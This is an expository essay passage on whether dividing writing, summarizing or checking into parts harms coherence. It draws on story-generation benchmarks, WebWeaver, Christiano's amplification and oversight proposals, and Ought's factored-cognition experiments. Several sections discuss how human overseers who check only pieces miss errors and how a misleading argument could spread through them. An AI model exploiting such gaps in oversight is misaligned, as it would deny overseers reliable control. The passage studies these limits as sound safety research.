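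## Is a text written in parts less coherent than one written in a single pass?

Wan and Chen compared generating a story in one pass with four ways of writing it in parts, and found the one-pass method more consistent than some and less consistent than others. One might expect a single pass to be more consistent because everything the model has written stays in its context window, so it needs no record of earlier chapters. If Anna burns the letters in chapter 3, that sentence is still in the window when the model writes chapter 9.

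### Five methods with the same model

Two models wrote 10,000-word stories with each method, and the judge counted contradictions per 10,000 words:

| Method | What each writing step receives | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pass | The prompt | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| DOME | A changing outline and facts from a knowledge graph | 16.8 | 11.4 |
| StoryWriter | A plan of events and a compressed history | 11.8 | 7.7 |
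| Rolling summary | A fixed outline and the summary | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| NstAgent | A fixed outline, the narrative state, and earlier chapters on request | 6.4 | 6.8 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the same target length, DOME produced 80% more contradictions than a single pass, while NstAgent produced 31% fewer. Dividing the work can therefore hurt or help coherence, depending on the design and especially on what is passed from one step to the next. The effect also depends on the model, since StoryWriter did clearly worse than a single pass with DeepSeek-V4-Flash but slightly better with Luna.

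There is strong evidence that NstAgent produces fewer contradictions than a single pass on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 4.0 fewer. On Luna the interval is 0.3 to 2.2 fewer, and the difference is not significant on the more cautious count. The rolling summary tied with a single pass on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The judge also graded the quality of the writing from 1 to 10. One pass, the rolling summary and NstAgent scored between 8.7 and 9.3. StoryWriter scored 7.4 and 8.4 with the two models, and DOME scored 4.9 and 7.0. The way StoryWriter and DOME divide the work seems to have harmed the quality of the writing as well as the consistency of the facts.

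DOME's figures are less certain because its sample was smaller. Wan and Chen also have an interest in NstAgent, their own system, and some of the gap may reflect how well their adapted versions of DOME and StoryWriter ran. ConWriter's developers, who had a similar interest in their own system, got the opposite order for DOME and a single call. In their tests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the original ConStory-Bench checker, DOME had an error density of 0.74 and a single call had 1.32, although the single-call figure rests on only five stories.

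### What else differed between the methods

The two best methods, the rolling summary and NstAgent, divided the work, but they also started from a premise and a chapter outline that the same model had written beforehand. The one-pass writer had only the prompt. Both models reason before they answer, so the one-pass writer could have made its own plan, but nothing required it to plan in detail.

The comparison lacks a single call that starts from the same outline, so NstAgent's lead could come partly from planning. The tie between one pass and the rolling summary is also hard to interpret. If an outline makes stories more consistent, then writing in parts with a rolling summary must have made them less consistent, and the outline offset the loss.

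The methods also used very different amounts of computation. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a one-pass story took about 32,500 output tokens, including reasoning and rejected attempts, while NstAgent took 159,000 and the rolling summary 252,000. A one-pass story cost $0.02, compared with $0.17 for NstAgent and $0.19 for the rolling summary.

With the budget for one NstAgent story, then, a single-call writer could produce seven or eight stories and keep the best, or write one and use the rest of the budget to check it. Choosing among drafts improved coherence in the Re3 experiment, but Wan and Chen did not let the one-pass writer do this. Their comparison is a fair test of the two methods as they stand, but a less fair test of whether writing in parts itself helps.

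### Different methods make different errors

Wan and Chen also published the counts for each type of error. Four types show where the methods differ most, again in contradictions per 10,000 words:

| Type of error | Model | One pass | StoryWriter | Rolling summary | NstAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.56 | 1.29 | 1.56 | 1.26 |
| Numbers | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.55 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
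| Durations | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Durations | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Shifts of style | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Shifts of style | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Abandoned plot elements | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | 1.38 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Abandoned plot elements | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.71 | 1.09 | 0.86 | 1.02 |

Among these four methods, one pass had the most errors, or tied for the most, in both numbers and durations. This is surprising because a one-pass writer always has the exact figure it needs in its context, while a writer that works from a summary may not. With Luna, these two error types account for NstAgent's entire lead over one pass, and the differences on all the other types roughly cancel out.

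The earlier figures were in the model's context, so the model must have failed to look back at them or to do the arithmetic. One possible reason is that a single call typically puts most of the reasoning before the first sentence, while a system that writes chapter by chapter makes the model stop and reason before every chapter. If Anna is 34 at the start and the story covers eleven years, a pause before the last chapter gives the model a chance to work out that she is now 45. Nobody has tested this explanation.

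Luna's one-pass stories had almost no shifts of style and the fewest abandoned plot elements, two faults one might expect more of in a text written in parts. StoryWriter's stories had far more of both with either model, perhaps because of how the parts were joined. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NstAgent's stories had fewer of both than one-pass stories, so writing in parts does not have to cause these faults.

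In tests by Li and colleagues, who made ConStory-Bench, errors of narrative and style made up 10% of the errors in SuperWriter's stories and less than 2% of those in DOME's. DOME's share was also smaller than the share in stories GPT-5 wrote in a single call.

### Why rankings of whole systems are weak evidence

ConStory-Bench covers many models that write in one call and two systems that write in several steps, SuperWriter and DOME. These are the results for both systems and some of the single-call models:

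| System | How it writes | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length (words) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | One call | 0.113 | 9,050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One call | 0.520 | 8,929 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | One call | 0.541 | 3,724 |
| LongWriter-Zero | One call, after training for length | 0.669 | 13,393 |
| SuperWriter | Several steps | 0.674 | 6,036 |
| DOME | Several steps | 1.033 | 8,399 |
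| MiniMax-M1 | One call | 3.447 | 1,442 |

GPT-5's error density was about a sixth of SuperWriter's and a ninth of DOME's. This shows that a strong model can write a fairly consistent story of 9,000 words without an elaborate system. It is unclear whether dividing the work caused the other systems' errors, because Li and colleagues do not name the models that did the writing in SuperWriter and DOME. If those models were weaker than GPT-5, the systems could have improved their writing and still had a higher error density than GPT-5.

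Even among texts written in a single call, the choice of model makes a large difference. The density is more than 30 times as high for the worst model as for GPT-5. Both multi-step systems fall well within that range.

Even the order of the two systems depends on the measure. SuperWriter had the lower error density, but its stories were shorter. DOME did better on the ranking that also rewards length, with an average rank of 6.9 against SuperWriter's 8.0.

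Song ran all seven methods in the study on the same DeepSeek model, which avoided the problem of different models. On one grading scheme, SuperWriter came first for empathy, creativity and complexity. On a second, the plain prompt came first for coherence (6.9 out of 10) and clarity (7.4). Song treats this as a tendency rather than a firm result, and finds no systematic difference on the second scheme between the plain prompt and the more structured methods.

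### How long can a single pass be?

A model that writes a story in one pass has to produce the right length as well as keep the story consistent. Wan and Chen accepted a story only if its length was within 20% of the requested 10,000 words. DeepSeek-V4-Flash met this condition on 21% of its first attempts, and Luna on 74%. On average, DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed 1.9 calls to produce an accepted story and Luna needed 1.3.

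In Li and colleagues' tests, many models fell far short of the 8,000 to 10,000 words requested. Of those that wrote in one call, only GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LongWriter-Zero reached 8,000 words in more than half of their stories. GPT-4o averaged 1,241 words and never exceeded 3,000. Dividing the work makes length easier to control, since each step produces only one chapter or passage, but it doesn't guarantee the requested length. Of two systems that work this way, DOME reached 8,000 words in 68% of its stories and SuperWriter in only 18%.

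Wan and Chen did not test single-pass writing for targets of 20,000 words or more. Under their rule, a story with a 20,000-word target would need at least 16,000 words, or roughly 20,000 to 27,000 tokens. They capped each call at 32,768 tokens, including the model's reasoning. The leading models of late 2026 have output limits about four times as high, and Gemini 4 Argon's is about 30 times as high, so the cap does not indicate how much a single call can now return.

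A model trained mostly on short answers may stop early even when its output limit is high enough for a novel. Researchers have tried to change this by training models to write longer texts.

According to Wan and Chen, LongWriter fine-tuned a model on long texts that other models had generated. Those models used a form of hierarchical generation, so a model trained this way learns to write in one call by imitating texts written in parts. It could pick up the weaknesses of those texts as well as their length.

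*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) uses reinforcement learning instead of examples. Following its instructions, the model first thinks, which includes planning the structure, outlining, considering different approaches and checking its work, and then writes the finished text in the same response. It has a plan, as in hierarchical generation, but can also see everything it has already written. Because one call produces the whole text, a reward can apply to all of it. This avoids a problem in the 2021 summarizing experiment, where each step earned its own reward and none depended on the quality of the final summary.

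On ConStory-Bench, LongWriter-Zero averaged over 13,000 words, far more than any other system tested, with an error density close to SuperWriter's. That is encouraging about its consistency, though the checker may miss more errors in longer stories. Its control over length was less encouraging. Nearly a fifth of its stories were under 3,000 words, while those above 8,000 averaged roughly 18,000, about twice the requested length.

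A newer method, *R2-Write* (2026), trains models to reflect on and revise their work as they reason. It reports better results than LongWriter and LongWriter-Zero on WritingBench, the writing-quality test that Wan and Chen used. However, a higher quality score does not necessarily mean fewer contradictions. In Wan and Chen's study, Luna's one-pass stories scored almost exactly the same for quality as its NstAgent stories but had more contradictions.

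Training models to write much longer texts is difficult because, as Wan and Chen point out, good examples of novel-length writing are scarce and the computation required grows with the square of the length. They had no 100,000-word novel written in one pass to compare with NstAgent's, so it is unknown whether a single call could produce one with fewer contradictions. Some output limits now allow a novel of that length.

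### Reports written from sources

A writer of non-fiction usually starts with a body of evidence, and that changes what each step needs to see. Li, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *WebWeaver*, present a system from Alibaba that writes research reports from web pages. It uses two copies of a model, a planner and a writer:

1. The planner searches the web, stores evidence from each useful page, and writes an outline. It revises the outline as it finds more, about twice per report on average. Each section of the outline lists the evidence that belongs to it.
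2. The writer takes one section at a time. It retrieves the evidence listed for that section, considers it together with the sections already written, and writes the new section.
3. The system then removes that evidence from the writer's context, leaving a short placeholder, before the next section begins.

On one set of research tasks, the planner saved an average of 112 pages, with about 67,000 tokens of evidence. The writer turned this into a report of about 26,000 tokens in 25 steps.

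To test the value of showing the writer only part of the evidence, the researchers compared this system with a version that kept all of it in the writer's context. Both used Claude Sonnet 4:

| Measure | All the evidence | Each section's own evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insight | 42.7 | 50.0 |
| Readability | 43.8 | 49.8 |
| Support for claims | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| Accurate citations | 86.7% | 93.4% |

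(For insight and readability, a model judge compares each report with a reference report, and 50 means that the two are equally good.)

The narrower view did better on every measure. In Wan and Chen's novels, by contrast, removing access to earlier chapters led to more contradictions. The two findings are compatible because WebWeaver hides only evidence. The sections already written stay in view, so the writer can keep its terms and argument consistent with them. Before the writing starts, the planner also identifies which evidence each section will need. A novel's outline can't do this for facts the model invents while writing.

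The version with all the evidence and the version with selected evidence both wrote their reports in several steps, so the experiment does not compare writing in parts with writing in one pass. It shows that a step can work better with less material if that material is well chosen. Length may also have affected the scores, because the version with selected evidence produced longer reports and model judges may score longer answers higher.

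How well the model carried out each step also mattered. With a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, the same system gave accurate citations only 25% of the time. Training that model on about 6,400 examples of successful planning and writing raised the figure to 86%. The system's design was the same in both cases, so dividing the work well helps little if the model can't carry out the steps.

The researchers also argue that systems which write all sections in parallel often produce reports with inconsistent content and style. This is plausible, since such a system writes each section without access to the others, but the main experiments do not include a parallel version. They also do not count contradictions or repetitions between sections. Readability is the closest of the measures to global coherence, but a report can be easy to read even if its sections contradict each other.

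There is some evidence that repetition is a problem in text written in parts. *LongEval* (2025) tested models from 2024 on texts such as research papers and blog posts, and found that avoiding redundancy remained one of the main challenges. The finding does not show whether the models would have repeated themselves less in a single pass. But repetition is an obvious risk when a system writes sections separately. For example, three sections of a report on ferries may all need the term "lifeline route", and if each is written without access to the others, each may define it.

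Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation*, try to prevent repetition before the writing starts. Their system breaks web pages into single facts, sorts the facts into groups, and derives the headings of the article from the groups. It then assigns each fact m to the one heading l whose meaning is closest:

l* = the heading l for which sim(m, l) is highest

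Yu and colleagues' system assigns each fact to at most one section at each level, so the article is less likely to repeat it. The model writes each section from that section's facts, and a final step polishes the whole article for coherence and consistency. The articles averaged between 2,000 and 2,500 words, short enough to process whole in that step. Yu and colleagues compared their system with two others that also write section by section, so their results can't show whether writing in a single pass would have worked better.

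Assigning each fact to only one section could itself create contradictions. Suppose the system writes an article about Anna's island and assigns the fire that destroyed the harbour in 1950 to the history section. The step that writes the economy section doesn't receive that fact, so it might say the harbour has been busy without interruption since 1900. Only the final polishing step would receive both sections.

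## Do the failures show a limit of decomposition or of particular designs?

A better design could keep the article about Anna's island from contradicting itself by giving the fact about the harbour fire to every step that needs it. It is less clear that any design would help with other failures, such as a summary that misses the tension in Clara's marriage. Before the 2021 book experiment, researchers were already arguing about whether many people who each see little of a problem can together do what one person who understands all of it can do.

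### Amplification and the relativity textbook

Paul Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016) described how to build a stronger system out of many calls to a weaker one. Suppose the weaker system can't correctly answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, but it can give the facts that people use to measure solubility, including that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. Someone who asks for those facts one at a time can work out that sugar is about six times as soluble.

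Christiano, who later helped manage the team behind the book experiment, also defined a limit of decomposition, an *obstruction*, as a line between weaker and stronger systems that amplification cannot cross, however many calls it makes.

Christiano's hardest example is a textbook on general relativity written by people who each work for one day and have never encountered calculus. If nobody can learn the theory in a day, the understanding has to be spread over many people, who must still write individual sentences that explain it correctly. Christiano commented that this "sounds like a hard problem."

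### The case for a limit

Some judgments may be possible only for a reader who has taken in the whole document. Christiano gives an artificial case where this is certainly true. Suppose a person's brain contains a random rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every sequence of bits, and the only way to learn the value for a sequence is to give the person all of it, one bit per second. A process that lasts an hour can't find the value for a sequence that takes two hours. Splitting the sequence doesn't help, because the value for the whole can't be worked out from the values for the halves. If judging whether a novel's ending is earned works like this, only someone who reads the entire novel can do it.

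The stopped clock and Clara's marriage also support this side. No step has the information that would prompt a question about the clock, and chapter summaries drop the faint signs of trouble in the marriage before any step can combine them. Xu and colleagues call it the "silo effect" when a task needs reasoning across the whole input and a system loses that reasoning by cutting the input into chunks. Better models can't raise the result above a certain level in such cases.

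### The case for a better design

Xu and colleagues define that ceiling for a chosen note format, so a different format could have a higher one. The trees that summarized novels were also close to the simplest possible. A program fixed the divisions in advance, the procedure ran once, each step passed up only a summary, and in most versions no later step could return to the book.

Wu and colleagues describe a more flexible general scheme, in which a model learns both to *decompose* a task, by asking for answers to simpler tasks, and to *respond* to it using those answers. In their experiment, a program did all the decomposing and the model learned only to respond. The results therefore can't show what a model that chose its own questions would have missed.

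Christiano sketched several richer arrangements, each of which adds to the one before:

- A helper thinks about the problem first and offers a hint.
- A leader puts questions to helpers and reads their answers.
- Every helper can call further helpers, and messages can contain *pointers*, which are references to other helpers. A short message can then stand for a large amount of material.
- An external memory holds the whole input. Messages can point to places in it, and any helper can run a program on it.

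The last arrangement resembles the recursive language models that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab later tested, and it would likewise let a later step search chapter 4 for the stopped clock. This works well for details whose importance becomes clear later, but it helps less with a pattern that no passage points out. *Factored Cognition*, a list of projects by Ought, an organization that studied how to divide thinking into parts, includes Mosaic, a prototype for splitting questions in this way, with pointers.

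The argument about whole readers also has a weakness, because people read in pieces too. A reader sees only a small part of the text at a time and builds her sense of the whole from those parts. She remembers far more than a 200-word summary could hold, but that is a difference in what gets carried forward. Her opinion halfway through a novel is also a good predictor of her opinion at the end.

"Possible in principle" is too weak a standard to settle the dispute. If a language model can write the relativity textbook, people who know no physics could also write it, given enough centuries, by doing the model's multiplications and additions by hand. But they couldn't tell whether the book was right, so this wouldn't help anyone who wanted to supervise the work.

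### How little can each person see?

Christiano's later proposals limit what each person can read much more tightly, for security. If people can read anything, a misleading argument could persuade one of them and spread through that person's answers. In *low-bandwidth oversight*, each person can receive only messages from a fixed, finite set. Christiano guessed that 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and 10³⁰ probably unsafe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, those numbers correspond to phrases of two words and about seven words. In *high-bandwidth oversight*, a person can read whatever fits into a period of between 15 minutes and a day. The systems for summarizing and writing novels are closer to the second kind.

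In the low-bandwidth version, a table with one response for each possible message could replace a person, so the work can't depend on anyone's feel for the material. The less of the material each person sees, the more of the work has to be written out as an explicit procedure. For example, a translator who sees a sentence only in fragments can't use their intuition for the language and translates worse, unless someone can write down how that intuition worked.

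Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, writes in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that he can't see any one concrete setup in which the whole scheme works. He thinks that solving one difficulty tends to make others worse. The experiments with novels give this some support. Longer passages, fuller notes and access to the source all helped in places, but they bring each step closer to reading the whole book. However, Yudkowsky was criticizing a plan for supervising very powerful AI, which has to meet more conditions at once than a system that summarizes novels.

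Critics also point to companies, where ten engineers can design a machine that none could design alone. But these engineers constantly explain things to each other and end up with overlapping knowledge of the whole. The best fix for a fault in a laser may be a change to the software, which a laser specialist working alone would never suggest. A hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each would probably fail. Defenders reply that copies of one model don't compete for promotion, and that a good way of working together has to be developed only once for all of them. Neither side can get much further by analogy, since dividing work succeeds on production lines but often fails in design teams.

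### What exhaustive checking would prove

For one kind of error the dispute has a clear answer. If two chapters contradict each other, a step that sees both of them can detect it, so a system could simply check every pair. Suppose a novel has 40 chapters of 2,500 words, and a person reads at the pace of the 2021 raters, about 12 hours for a book of this length:

| Chapters read together | Checks needed | Words read in total | Time for one person |
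| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 780 | 3.9 million | 470 hours |
| 3 | 9,880 | 74 million | 8,900 hours |
| 4 | 91,390 | 914 million | 110,000 hours |

Checking every pair of pieces means reading 3.9 million words, 39 times the length of the book. That is impractical for a person but feasible for a model. The words come to roughly 5 to 6.5 million tokens, and Wan and Chen's system used 7.5 million input tokens to write a novel as long as the book. Checking every group of four would take over a billion tokens.

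A model that sees only part of a document at a time can still detect contradictions, as long as each one involves few chapters and someone can state what would count as a conflict. This rules out the strongest version of the claim that decomposition itself is limited, at least for errors of this kind.

The calculation assumes a perfect checker. If a checker wrongly reported a conflict in 1% of sound groups, it would raise about 8 false alarms for pairs, 99 for triples and 914 for groups of four. Some would occur because the checker reads only the chapters in one group, as with the bridge to Anna's island. The system would have to search the other chapters for an explanation to clear up each false alarm.

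A practical system also has to choose which groups of chapters to check. An index of shared names and objects could miss the link between the ferry and Anna's walk home, just as DOME's search could. Checking every pair avoids this choice, but the number of groups to check rises steeply if conflicts can involve more than two chapters.

Theme is harder to check than proportion, which needs only word counts, but a system that divides the work can sometimes detect it. Suppose Clara leaves the room soon after her husband arrives in each of 20 chapters, and that such an exit is 1.3 times as likely in an unhappy marriage as in a happy one. Two exits multiply the odds that the marriage is unhappy by 1.3², or about 1.7, so a checker that sees only two chapters has very little evidence. Twenty exits multiply the odds by 1.3²⁰, or about 190, so a step that receives a one-line note about the marriage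 from each chapter could identify it as unhappy with near certainty.

The signs in this example are faint, but no single step has to see all 20 chapters. The system loses them only if nobody asked for notes on the marriage. The arithmetic is also valid only if the exits are independent, which they may not be. If Clara leaves every time because the choir meets at six, 20 exits are little more evidence than one. A judgment is much more likely to reveal a real limit of decomposition if it depends on how the signs affect each other's meaning than if it only depends on many of them.

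### Ought's experiments with people

Ought studied *factored cognition*, its term for solving a complex mental task by repeatedly dividing it into self-contained subtasks. A subtask is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing anything about the larger task.

*Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment that ran from September to November 2018. Each player worked on a programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The players solved some of the problems this way, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

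One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading. Players made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Debugging was harder to pass on because it often required knowing both the problem and the code. One person involved thought it remained open whether decomposition itself was the limit, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each explain the difficulties. Ten minutes per person is also a severe limit, even compared with how much text is visible at each step in most of the systems for novels.

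Ought (2020) then studied checking, in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. For each of 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert, an expert read the whole review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations to rebut it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was to be true. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

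| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a longer argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method worked. Ought chose the passing mark for each row after seeing the data, and another reasonable mark would lower the last row to 59%. A judge who rejected every claim would have been right 51% of the time. Ought says that the results don't show whether the longer arguments did better than the short ones, and some of the judges of longer arguments saw more text. The experiment is modest evidence that people can catch some bad arguments piece by piece, but it provides no evidence that dividing more finely helps.

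The individual failures are more informative. In one, the false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties. Someone who read the whole review would know this from scattered remarks, such as a mention that one activist is a college graduate. The expert rebutting the claim could quote only about 200 characters and couldn't convey this.

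In symbols, a claim S may look likely given a quotation q but very unlikely given the full text t as well:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

This happened with reviews of about 5,000 characters, far shorter than a chapter, which is evidence for a limit of decomposition. But the rules allowed rebuttals only as quotations. If explanations had been allowed, an expert could have made the point with "these people are in their twenties", which is under 40 characters. Ought proposed allowing such explanations but had not yet tried it.

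Another review praises a film mainly by describing its scenes. The paragraph as a whole is clearly positive, though each sentence alone gives little indication of the film's quality. Such indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to 6 of the method's 12 wrong rejections of true claims under one setting. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to 8, so even these cases don't isolate the effect of dividing the text. Ought expected larger arguments to capture this kind of evidence, but the experiment did not include any.

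### Worse work and unnoticed errors

The claim that divided work comes out worse is easily confused with the claim that people who check only the pieces would fail to notice. The relay bears on the first claim, since the players were producing solutions. The film reviews bear on the second, because the experts who wrote the arguments had read everything and only the checking was divided.

Either claim can be true without the other. Wan and Chen's system wrote in parts and produced fewer contradictions than the same model did in a single pass, so dividing the work did no overall harm there. Conversely, a model could read a whole novel in one call and write a summary with the wrong ending, and a person who checked a few passages against the summary might miss the mistake.

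Ought's results suggest how errors get through. Judges tended to believe what they read, and their average estimates were mostly above 50% even for false claims. Under the setting Ought used to study mistakes, the method accepted nine false claims out of 25. In eight of those nine, the judges didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political message spread abroad. The subclaims all looked relevant, and they established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. They didn't establish that the reviewer was glad because of the political message, and the actual reason was the film's artistic treatment of history.

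Stricter standards catch more of these errors but also reject good work. If each sound step passes 90% of the time, a sound four-step argument passes 66% of the time, and a tree of 111 sound steps almost never passes. For that tree to pass 90% of the time, each step would have to pass 99.9% of the time.

People can confirm an error much more easily than they can confirm that there is none. Once a model has put the two scenes with Anna's letters side by side, anyone can confirm the conflict. A person who sees only small parts of the document can therefore supervise a search for errors fairly well by checking the ones it reports, but can't judge from the reports alone how many it missed.

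### Research reports and proofs

Novels may be an unusually hard case because so much in them is implied. A formal proof, by contrast, can be checked in pieces because its author has written down every dependency. Each line names the earlier lines it follows from, so a checker can confirm a step by reading only that line and the ones it names, and the proof is valid if every step is.

Writing down how the steps of a task depend on each other doesn't make the steps reliable. EleutherAI, an AI research group, had GPT-3 solve arithmetic problems by dividing them into smaller ones. The rules of arithmetic specify exactly how the parts combine, yet mistakes and badly formed answers with unbalanced brackets became more frequent as the problems became more deeply nested. GPT-3 is very old, so the result is weak evidence about current models. But it does illustrate that arithmetic differs from fiction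 in that one wrong step ruins a calculation, while a wrong detail in a chapter summary usually spoils only part of the result.

Research reports fall somewhere between novels and proofs. In Wu and colleagues' example of a report on climate change, someone could work out the effect of reducing food waste without seeing the rest. The evidence from non-fiction is also fairly encouraging. The six non-fiction books in the 2021 experiment ranked near the top, and WebWeaver's reports improved when the writer saw only the evidence chosen for each section.

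But the film reviews were non-fiction too, and their meaning still depended on scattered context. The climate report has a similar weakness. Suppose one step finds that cutting food waste would save 3 units of emissions, and another finds that eating less meat would save 4. If both estimates include the same 2 units, from meat that people buy and throw away, the two measures together save 5 units, not 7. The total can be wrong even though both findings are correct and well supported. Requiring every estimate to list the emissions it covers can prevent this, because the overlap is then visible when the estimates are added up. But somebody has to think of that requirement before dividing the work, or be able to send the steps back to their sources afterwards.
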